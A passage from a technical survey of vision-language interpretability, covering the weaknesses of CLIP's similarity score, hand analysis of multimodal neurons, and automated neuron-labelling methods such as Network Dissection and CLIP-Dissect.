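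In real models the benefit is less dependable than in the example. *TowerBridge* (2026) tested several ways of subtracting means on 24 models, and none improved any model's ability to match MS-COCO photographs with captions. Schrodi and colleagues found one likely reason. For each class in a set of 100, they ranked the other classes by similarity, once using images and once using text. In CLIP, about half of all pairs of classes came in the opposite order in the two rankings, as one would expect if the rankings were unrelated. This measure gives the order of distant classes as much weight as that of close ones, so it probably exaggerates the problem. Still, subtracting a mean moves all the texts by the same amount, so it can't correct such differences. It makes scores easier to read but is unlikely to make CLIP more accurate.

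### Do embeddings add up?

Describing an embedding as a sum of concepts only makes sense if CLIP's embeddings roughly add. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right. They embedded the canvas and each picture separately, then fitted the canvas's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. They ran the same test on text by joining two captions.

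| Inputs | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | Cosine between sum and combined embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MS-COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The combined embedding is something like an average of its parts, with neither picture dominating. Bhalla and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that CLIP's embeddings are linear. Their caution seems right, because a cosine of 0.76 means that the weighted sum accounts for only about 58% of the squared length of the combined embedding (0.76²), leaving 42% unexplained. For captions, about 23% is unexplained. The blank half of the canvas may account for some of the unexplained part for images.

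Some of the agreement also arises because image embeddings occupy a narrow region. If all image embeddings had a cosine of 0.47 with one another, as in Liang and colleagues' measurement, the best weighted sum of two unrelated pictures would already have a cosine of 0.55 with any third picture. The fair baseline for the 0.76 is therefore 0.55, not zero. The weights were also fitted separately to each pair, so the test doesn't show that fixed weights could predict the embedding of a new combination.

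The test supports treating "dog" and "bicycle" as separate components of an embedding. It provides little evidence about how the components relate to each other, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If embeddings were exactly sums of word vectors, "a red cube and a blue sphere" would have the same embedding as "a blue cube and a red sphere". Any difference between their embeddings must therefore be in the part that the sum leaves out.

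### Which word belongs to which object

CLIP's score often fails to distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right in 63% of these cases, where guessing gives 50%. In another part, two objects swap attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door, and CLIP was right in 62% of cases. When it had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, it succeeded in 46% of cases on the MS-COCO collection and 59% on Flickr30k, where guessing gives 20%.

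The same study explains why training had not prevented this. Most of the models it tested found the right photograph for a caption nearly as often when the caption's words were shuffled. A collection seldom contains both a photograph of a horse eating grass and one that fits the reversed caption, so a model can usually find the right photograph without using word order. CLIP is trained on the same matching task, so ignoring word order does little to hurt its performance in training.

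Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further with swapped captions as extra wrong answers, and with similar photographs in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, reached 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, and 86% on word order in MS-COCO. Later methods also improved more on relations and order than on attributes. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 14.4 points on ARO's relations, 21.9 on order and 5.8 on attributes.

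These gains look smaller on a stricter test. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) uses 1,776 pairs of nearly identical pictures that differ by a single edit, such as a tin that is red in one and blue in the other. A model passes a pair only if both correct matches of picture and caption score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, and all 22 models with separate image and text encoders did worse. OpenAI's small vision transformer passed 4.4%, NegCLIP 7.0%, MetaCLIP 2 8.9%, and the best model, a version of SigLIP 2, 13.9%.

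The models passed 17% to 52% of the tests when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% when two objects exchanged colours. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically score the wrong assignment higher, but a model that is nearly insensitive to the swap could do just as badly. If "a red tin and a blue bottle" scores 0.01 higher than "a blue tin and a red bottle" on every picture, a model that otherwise ignores the swap will choose the first caption both times and fail. The chance rate of 16.7% applies when the four scores are unrelated, which is not the case here. The results do show that the raw score is useless for most such distinctions.

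Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. *Auto-Comp* (2026) also found that SigLIP models were consistently better than standard CLIP, and that linking colours with objects is harder in a full scene than against a white background. DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed machine-written captions, was the only model to pass more than 16.7% of the colour swaps in CompoSET, with a score of 18.6%. Models that generate text and process the picture and caption together can do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by then an older model, passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 cases.

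Neuron labels are less reliable when they combine several things. If a neuron responds to black jackets and the probe images often show them under a blue sky, "a blue jacket" may fit almost as well as "a black jacket". A neuron that responds to people riding horses could get a label about horses beside people, and labels that say what is above or behind what are equally unreliable. Single-word labels avoid these mistakes because they have no attributes or relations to mix up, but they can't describe a neuron that responds only to a combination.

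### Information that the score doesn't use

A bad score could mean that an encoder's embedding doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, or that the comparison between the two embeddings doesn't use that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, argue for the second explanation. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured shapes. For scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped in 58% of cases.

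They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify the colour of a particular object from a single embedding. For example, a probe for cubes should output "red" for a red cube beside a blue sphere. The probes were right 96% of the time on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings, even for combinations that were not in their training data. Random guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12% of the time.

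But chance accuracy is too low a baseline for these probes. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise the colours in a scene without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image result is therefore stronger evidence of such links than the text result. But it weakens in crowded scenes, where accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

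Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied every text embedding by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. CLIP's accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. The matrix changed only the text embeddings, so it couldn't add information about a picture, and the link between colour and object must already have been in the image embedding. On ARO's real photographs, the same method raised accuracy on relations from 63% to 82% but on attributes only from 63% to 69%. It also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

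The evidence for this limitation is good for simple scenes and weaker for ordinary photographs. The limitation matters when labelling neurons because a neuron in CLIP could respond only to red cubes even though no phrase has a score that singles them out. A trained matrix might recover the right phrase, but it needs suitable training examples, and the result is no longer CLIP's own similarity score.

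### What captions seldom mention

Captions usually name the main object in a picture and leave out most of its properties. Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 models and found that the embeddings of most depended more on objects than on attributes. This bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is in the picture. When every caption in an artificial dataset of digits gave the digit's thickness, the model became biased towards thickness. Rarity of attribute words doesn't explain the bias, since they were more common than object words in the captions of a large web collection. A neuron for a material, texture or type of lighting may therefore be labelled with the name of an object that often has that property, such as "umbrella" for a neuron that responds to wet surfaces.

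People also rarely write about what a picture lacks. Koishigarina and colleagues list negation among the known weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder. A model that treats a caption as a collection of words will place "a street without cars" near pictures of cars, because "cars" is the most informative word in it. A neuron that responds to empty streets could then get a label for the opposite of what it detects. Reversing the direction of a text's embedding doesn't solve this. Bhalla and colleagues found that even words with clear opposites, such as "day" and "night", don't have opposite embeddings, and "tiger" has no obvious opposite. So a strongly negative score isn't evidence that a neuron responds to the absence of something.

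Recent models still have trouble with numbers. CompoSET includes pairs of pictures that differ only in how many objects of one kind they contain, and the models' failures were concentrated in edits of quantity and position and in most edits of activity. Any label that distinguishes "two dogs" from "three dogs", or one person from a small group, is therefore suspect.

### How the wording changes the score

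The prompt templates described earlier raise CLIP's accuracy, but small changes in wording can also give a wrong phrase the highest score. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but false detail to short, correct descriptions of MS-COCO photographs. For instance, they compared a picture of a log with "log" and "log and zebras". CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the false detail was a relation between objects. Guessing would have given 50%, so adding a false detail raised the score more often than it lowered it.

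Kargi and colleagues improved results by breaking captions into objects and relations and training CLIP to score each part higher than a slightly altered version of that part. The earlier 34.0% figure rose to 76.4%, and average accuracy at choosing captions on 16 other benchmarks rose by 5.8 points to 57.8%.

With unmodified CLIP, a concept set that mixes single words with longer phrases is likely to produce labels that are too specific. A neuron that responds to all dogs might be labelled "a dog on a skateboard", even though few of those dogs are on skateboards. Particular words can also have an advantage. Delisle and Perona cite an earlier test of spatial relations in which a small CLIP model chose the right caption in 92.2% of cases where the answer was "on" but in only 22.3% where it was "under". Comparing a phrase's score with its own average over many images would remove a constant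 advantage for "on", but it wouldn't make the score distinguish "on" from "under" if it didn't already.

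## Examining single neurons in CLIP by hand

A researcher can avoid many of the problems with CLIP's similarity score by ignoring it and looking directly at what activates a neuron. Goh and colleagues did this for the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models. RN50-x4, the model they studied most, has 2,560 neurons in that layer. Many of the best-known examples of CLIP neurons come from their article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their procedure has five steps:

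1. Run a large collection of images through the image encoder and look at the ones that activate the neuron most.
2. Generate an image that activates the neuron strongly. If the neuron seems to respond to several kinds of thing, steer the generated image towards one of them, such as faces.
3. Make a picture of each word in a dictionary and see which words activate the neuron most.
4. Search for the text whose match with an image rises most when the neuron is active.
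5. Collect images from the whole range of activations, have someone who can't see the activations sort them into categories, and plot the share of each category at each level.

OpenAI released the weights of RN50-x4 and put top images and generated images for all of these neurons in Microscope, an online catalogue. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists OpenAI's code for some of the article's diagrams, last updated in March 2021. The fifth step takes the most human work. Goh and colleagues published plots of this kind for only three neurons, and one of the researchers labelled more than 1,500 images to make them.

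### Top images and generated images

A neuron's top images usually suggest a subject, but they don't show which part of the picture the neuron responds to. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, describe a neuron in a vision transformer whose top image shows a lizard on a gravel road. An image generated for the same neuron looks like gravel. When they mapped the neuron's activation over the photograph, it was high on the road and low on the lizard.

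The method that generates such images is called feature visualization. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Ghiasi and colleagues look for the image x that maximises

$$\sum_{k}\big[A(a_k(x))-\lambda\,TV(a_k(x))\big]$$

Here A is the neuron's activation summed over all patches. Each a_k is a random distortion that shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, changes its colours and adds noise, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little. TV (total variation) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Subtracting it discourages speckle, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues used eight distorted copies at each of 400 steps, and a visualization took at most 90 seconds.

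A generated image can contain things researchers wouldn't have thought to look for. When Goh and colleagues visualized a neuron for South Africa, the image contained the word "Imbewu", which they then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

It can also be too narrow. For one CLIP neuron, Ghiasi and colleagues got an image of a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the neuron most also showed many copies of other objects. The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general, and a crowd is just one example.

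In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how much people learn about a neuron from real photographs and from generated images. They tested 84 neurons from each of nine models, including two CLIP models. Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further photographs activated it more. Workers who saw real photographs chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Generated images helped less in every model where the researchers compared the two. Photographs are therefore the better place to start, and generated images are most useful for settling a specific question, such as whether a neuron responds to the lizard or the gravel.

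### Steering a visualization towards one theme

Goh and colleagues found that many CLIP neurons respond to several kinds of image, which they call facets. A neuron for happiness, for example, responds to smiles and to the word "joy". Ordinary feature visualization tends to produce a confusing mixture of the facets or show only one.

Their solution, faceted feature visualization, uses a set of example images for the desired theme. For faces, they took photographs from two collections of faces and trained a linear classifier to separate them from ordinary pictures using the activations of an earlier layer. They then generated an image that maximises

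$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The function g computes the earlier layer's activations from the image, f computes the neuron's activation from those, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much the neuron's activation would rise with each earlier activation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the bracket estimates each earlier activation's contribution to the neuron's activation. The second term is therefore large when the contributions come from activations that the classifier associates with faces.

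Suppose the earlier layer has a channel for eyes with activation 5 and one for smiles with activation 2, and the classifier gives both a weight of 1. The neuron doesn't respond to eyes (gradient 0) but does respond to smiles (gradient 3). The second term is then 5 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, all of it from the smile. The simpler term w·g(x) would be 5 + 2 = 7, mostly from the eyes, and would favor images of faces whether or not the faces activated the neuron. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler term and got far worse images.

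With the face theme, the emotion neurons produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. But an image steered towards faces is likely to look something like a face anyway. The method is good for finding out which faces a neuron responds to, once photographs have shown that it responds to faces.

### Pictures of words, and the text that matches a neuron

CLIP's image encoder can read text to some extent, so people can fool it by adding written words to a picture. Showing it images of dictionary words reveals neurons that would be hard to understand from photographs. One responds to the ending "-ing" in different font sizes and when the text is rotated. Its activation seems to depend roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce "-ing".

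Spelling may also explain some polysemantic neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that such a neuron might first respond to something superficial that two subjects share, like letters in their names, and then generalise to both subjects, but they could not rule out coincidence.

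All of this concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. The fourth step asks what the neuron adds to CLIP's output. If one ignores the way the attention pooling's weights for the locations change from image to image, the similarity score becomes

$$\text{score}(x,t)\approx\frac{x^{\top}Wt}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where x is the list of neuron activations, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. Raising neuron number k by one unit raises the numerator by the k-th entry of Wt. Goh and colleagues searched for texts that make this entry large by changing a text a little at a time and keeping the changes that helped.

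The search produced text that included "in a deep sleep" for a sleepiness neuron and "smile" for a happiness neuron, both mixed with hashtags and nonsense. The researchers picked the published examples from a set of 28 because they matched expectations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. The search also clarified some neurons with more than one role. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to jails also helps CLIP represent "persecuted", and its best-matching texts were about inmates.

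### Weak and negative activations

Most of a neuron's activations are close to zero, and larger activations become rapidly less common. A label based on the images that activate a neuron most may therefore not describe how it responds to most images.

To make an activation plot, Goh and colleagues divided the range from a neuron's most negative to its most positive activation into equal intervals and took the same number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. The labeller sorted the images into categories without knowing their activations. Otherwise, a labeller who expected a neuron to respond to Donald Trump might have put an ambiguous man at a rally in the "Trump" category because the activation was high. The labeller did know the hypothesis, though, and this influenced the choice of categories.

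The Donald Trump neuron is the only person neuron that Goh and colleagues found in every CLIP model they examined. To study it, they labelled about 650 images. Among images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its strongest negative activations came from pictures of rappers, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags.

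Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations. Most had activations between −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King were consistently at −4 or below, while a more general symbol, a group of black teenagers with raised fists, was at −2.5.

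Over its full range, this neuron looks more like a scale of how closely something is associated with Trump, with political opposites at the lower end. The top images alone would suggest that it detects only Trump himself. The negative values exist only before the ReLU, so later layers receive the same zero for a rainbow flag as for anything else below the threshold. These values still show what lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a rainbow flag next to Trump might reduce an activation that would otherwise be positive.

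Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for CLIP's East Africa neuron and found that its strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps and other national symbols. At medium levels, which are far more common, the neuron responded mostly to people's ethnicity. They suggest the difference arises because every picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. Someone who labelled the neuron only from its top images would miss its response to ethnicity, which is very important when checking CLIP for bias.

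The human label itself is also questionable. The word that activates this "East Africa" neuron most is "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa.

An activation plot shows what share of the images that strongly activate a neuron are of Trump, but not what share of Trump pictures strongly activate it. Suppose a million images include 2,000 of Trump, and 200 images have activations above 30 standard deviations, 190 of them showing Trump. The plot would show 95% at that level. Another 1,000 pictures of Trump could have activations near zero, along with 900,000 other images, and at about 0.1% of that group they would be too few to see on the plot. Goh and colleagues therefore also measured activations for pictures of particular people found through a web search. This reveals pictures of a person that don't strongly activate the neuron, but only pictures of the kind the search returns.

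Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much weaker activations matter in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, rather than in CLIP. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

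The totals in this test add up the size of every change, whether it helped or hurt, so a large number of tiny changes could inflate the share of the weaker activations. But *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a similar result from a different test, in which removing lower ranges of activation changed a network's predictions about as much as removing the highest range.

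People also find weaker activations much harder to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on a CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50, replacing the most extreme photographs in each question with others from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the guide images were generated. They argue that the harder test is fair because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly, which suggests that the neuron behaves the same way throughout. The East Africa neuron gives reason to doubt this, since a neuron's subject can evidently change along a smooth tail.

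### The kinds of neurons in the last layer

Goh and colleagues sorted a selection of neurons from the four models into families by hand. Some of them are:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region | place names, maps, buildings, clothing, wildlife | a northern hemisphere neuron that responds to moose and conifer forests |
| Person | photographs, drawings, the person's name, related symbols | a Jesus neuron that responds to crosses and crowns of thorns |
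| Emotion | facial expressions, body language, words | a surprise neuron that responds to "OMG!" and to mostly hidden faces |
| Time | seasons, times of day, years, eras | a morning neuron that responds to breakfast |
| Art style | how someone drew or photographed the image | neurons 75, 122 and 587 of RN50-x4 |
| Counting | several copies of the same person or thing | neurons 17, 202 and 310 of RN50-x4 |

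Zero-shot CLIP is hardly better than chance at counting objects, even though it has counting neurons. A neuron that responds to two or three copies of the same face doesn't give the model a general ability to count, and it may have little effect on the similarity score.

The region neurons respond to areas ranging in size from a hemisphere to the west coast of the United States. Many respond to their region on a world map, even an unlabelled one. To estimate how many region neurons there are, the researchers took the five words that activate each neuron most and checked how many were names of places, nationalities or currencies. In RN50-x4, all five were geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. This method misses neurons whose words are only indirectly regional, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". After allowing for these, the researchers estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional,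 or up to 8% with a looser definition.

About 4% of the region neurons were for Africa, which has around 15% of the world's population. CLIP may still be able to distinguish African countries, because it can represent a country with a combination of neurons.

### Combining neurons

CLIP recognises far more emotions than it has emotion neurons. To find out how, Goh and colleagues started from a sentence like "I am feeling bored" and used the score formula to calculate Wt, which gives each neuron's contribution to the match. They then looked for a few neurons that distinguish each emotion word from the others and removed by hand the ones that respond to fragments of spelling. In the results, "bored" is roughly relaxed plus grumpy, "jealous" is success plus grumpy, and "surprised" is celebration plus shock.

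Because the formula is approximate, the researchers tested the main neuron in each of these sums. They artificially raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word increased. This supports only the first term of each sum.

They also grouped the emotion words by the neurons associated with them. Two groups resembled the two dimensions psychologists often use, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is. Seven groups came close to a standard list of basic emotions, except that affection replaced disgust. The words came from a list psychologists use to draw diagrams of emotions, which may explain part of the resemblance.

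Combinations of a few neurons can also identify objects. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that used only three neurons per class on average. The right class was among its five best guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. One neuron for birds helped identify bald eagles, magpies and storks, and another neuron helped identify guitars, violins and banjos. The classifier learned from labelled photographs, so it shows how much information a few neurons contain, but zero-shot CLIP may combine them differently.

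CLIP can recognise some things that have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could often tell when a photograph was from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron or a sensible combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". They suspect that the information is in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated arrangement. A complete list of neuron labels would therefore leave out some of what CLIP can recognise.

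### Social associations

The neurons also contain associations that CLIP learned from the web. In RN50-x4, neuron 395 responds to both immigration and Latin America, and neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Another neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack" as well as "Islam" and "Muslim".

To check that this wasn't peculiar to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words. All the pictures show black text on a white background, so every pair of words has a high cosine similarity, about 0.98 for "terrorism" and "Muslim". To correct for this, they first subtracted the average activations for 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, higher than "terrorist" had with any other word that doesn't contain "terror".

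This is good evidence that the image encoder associates the two words when they appear as text in an image, but it doesn't show how the encoder responds to photographs of Muslims. Goh and colleagues also note that a neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. A neuron for hate speech, for instance, might help the model match a hateful image with a caption critical of it.

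The emotion sums are closer to evidence of biased behaviour, because they show what neurons contribute to the score. A neuron for overweight people contributes to "I feel confident", one for Asian culture to "I feel pressured", and one for LGBT symbols to "I feel accepted". According to the formula, a picture that activates one of these neurons scores higher with the corresponding sentence, whatever the people in it feel.

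### How well the findings have held up

The evidence for how typical the article's neurons are comes from a small sample. Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and they could not explain the remaining 6%. The unexplained group was only three neurons, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error, and other people might have judged the same neurons differently.

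A person can often find a theme in a handful of pictures even if the neuron doesn't respond to it, so the 76% needs a baseline. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but they didn't measure this.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared visualizations of raw neurons with visualizations of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a long learned list. Raters who didn't know which was which found the features clearly easier to interpret in every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed. The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no particular reason to be meaningful, so the gap could be smaller for the hidden units of an MLP or the channels of a ResNet.

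The 2021 study also covered only ResNets, and the researchers couldn't explain why feature visualization worked poorly on the largest of them. Ghiasi and colleagues later got the method to work on CLIP's vision transformers, but only for the hidden units of the MLPs. It produced noisy patterns for the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors that attention heads use to decide what to read and pass on. They suggest that each of the 768 numbers in these vectors has to represent too many features, while the MLP spreads the features over 3,072 hidden units.

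The death and music neurons mentioned earlier come from these transformers. The death neuron responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and the music neuron to speakers, record players and a performer. Other neurons respond to views from above or to before-and-after pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues found no such neurons in transformers trained only to classify images. This supports the claim that CLIP's neurons respond to abstract subjects in both types of encoder. But they give selected examples without a count. Their examples for death and music are photographs and generated images, which don't show whether the neurons also respond to the written words.

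*Color in Visual-Language Models* describes a more controlled test of multimodal neurons. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell made 495,000 pictures of colour names, each with the text in a second colour and the background in a third. A picture of the word "green" in red on blue separates the word's meaning from the colours in the image, which ordinary photographs rarely do. For each neuron, they took the pictures that activated it most and calculated what share of the total activation came from each colour as a word, a font colour or a background. Neurons that responded to only one colour's name became more common in deeper layers, but the multimodal colour neurons mentioned earlier did not.

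However, with only eleven colour names, a neuron that detects a double "e" would look like one that detects the word "green". The multimodal neurons are harder to explain this way because they must also respond to the colour itself.

Researchers have reported similar neurons in models that generate text, but "multimodal" usually means something different there. CLIP's image encoder receives the word "spider" as part of a picture, whereas *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a neuron multimodal if it responds both to pieces of an image and to pieces of ordinary text about the same thing. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports such neurons in a language model trained only on text before it received images. Changing their activations could remove a subject from the model's captions, which is direct evidence that the model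 uses them. Goh and colleagues had little evidence of this kind beyond their checks with blank images.

A single CLIP neuron may be too large a unit of analysis. Bu and Gandelsman split the effect of each neuron in the last ResNet layer among the attention heads that take it as input, but some of these neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that people could interpret later layers more easily than earlier ones in both of their CLIP models. The trend was much weaker in similar models trained only on ImageNet. The 76% came from the last layer, which may therefore be unusually easy to interpret. They also estimated that running their test on every neuron of GoogLeNet, a small classifier with about 7,000 neurons, would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost around $25,000.

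## Labelling the neurons of any vision network with CLIP

Examining every neuron in a network by hand takes too long, so researchers have automated the matching of neurons with words. An automatic method needs information about which words fit which pictures. In 2017 this came from human annotators, but CLIP later made it possible to do without them.

### Labels from marked pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections into one called Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Except for scenes and textures, the labels mark the pixels where each concept appears. To label a channel of a convolutional network:

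1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked area with the area that the annotators marked.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers:

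$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the area of image x where neuron k is above its threshold, and L_c(x) is the area labelled with concept c. If the neuron's areas add up to 1,000,000 pixels, the areas labelled "lamp" add up to 400,000, and the two overlap on 200,000, the IoU is 200,000 / 1,200,000, or about 0.17. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04.

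This cut-off is lenient, since two areas of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their pixels. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the network with the best results, a ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass it. The 0.5% threshold also rules out some correct labels. If a colour fills more than about an eighth of all the pixels, a neuron's marked area is too small to reach an IoU of 0.04 with it, however well the neuron detects that colour.

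Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowd workers, using neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

The method also made it possible to measure whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, while Goh and colleagues had only had an impression. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the scene classifier's last convolutional layer, which keeps all the information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The layer then detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, so single neurons do seem easier to interpret, at least for concepts in Broden.

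A neuron that responds to a concept missing from Broden scores badly, and adding a concept means marking more pixels. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) avoided the fixed list of concepts by training a captioning model, MILAN. To collect training data, they showed people the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks.

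MILAN learned from these descriptions to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the phrase d, and p(d), the probability of that phrase regardless of the neuron. It looks for the phrase with the highest value of log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d). The subtraction penalizes phrases that people use for many different neurons. MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human ones than Network Dissection's labels did, but it sometimes failed on unfamiliar subjects, such as when it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

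### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng replaced both kinds of annotation with CLIP's own scores. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, is the one outlined earlier for describing another network with CLIP's help. Nobody has to label the probe images, and they need not have anything to do with the concept set. For N probe images, the steps are:

1. CLIP embeds all the images and all the concepts. The dot products fill a matrix P, with one row for each image and one column for each concept.
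2. The network under study processes the same images. The neuron's average activation on each image gives a list of N numbers, its activation vector q.
3. A similarity function compares q with every column of P. The concept whose column matches best becomes the label.

The matrix doesn't depend on the neuron, so the same matrix can be used for every neuron in every network. On one graphics processor, CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours.

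### Four ways to compare a neuron with a concept

The choice of similarity function makes a very large difference. Suppose there are four probe images and two concepts, with these invented numbers:

| Probe image | Neuron's activation | CLIP's score for "dog" | CLIP's score for "leash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Poodle | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Street | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bowl of soup | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

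**Cosine similarity** between the activation vector and each column is the obvious choice. It gives the neuron the label "leash" (0.85) rather than "dog" (0.82), even though "dog" better fits both pictures that activate the neuron. The similarity for "dog" is lower because "dog" also scores higher on the street and the soup, which makes its column longer. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity works poorly in practice for the same reason: it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron much, which make up most of the probe images.

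**Rank reorder** uses only the order of CLIP's scores, not their size. It assigns the neuron's highest activation to the image with the highest score for the concept, the second highest activation to the next image, and so on. It then measures how far these reassigned activations are from the real ones. The difference is zero if the scores and the activations put the images in the same order.

**WPMI** (weighted pointwise mutual information) looks only at the set B of images that activate the neuron most, 28 of them in Oikarinen and Weng's tests:

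$$\text{WPMI}(t)=\sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The probability p(t | x) comes from a softmax over all the concepts' scores for image x, as in zero-shot classification. The second term has the same purpose as in MILAN. Since p(t) is the average over all the layer's neurons, the term is large for a concept that also fits the top images of the other neurons.

**SoftWPMI** avoids having to decide exactly how many images belong in B. Each image instead gets a probability of belonging:

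$$\text{SoftWPMI}(t)=\sum_{x}\log\big[1+p(x\in B)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big]-\lambda\log p(t)$$

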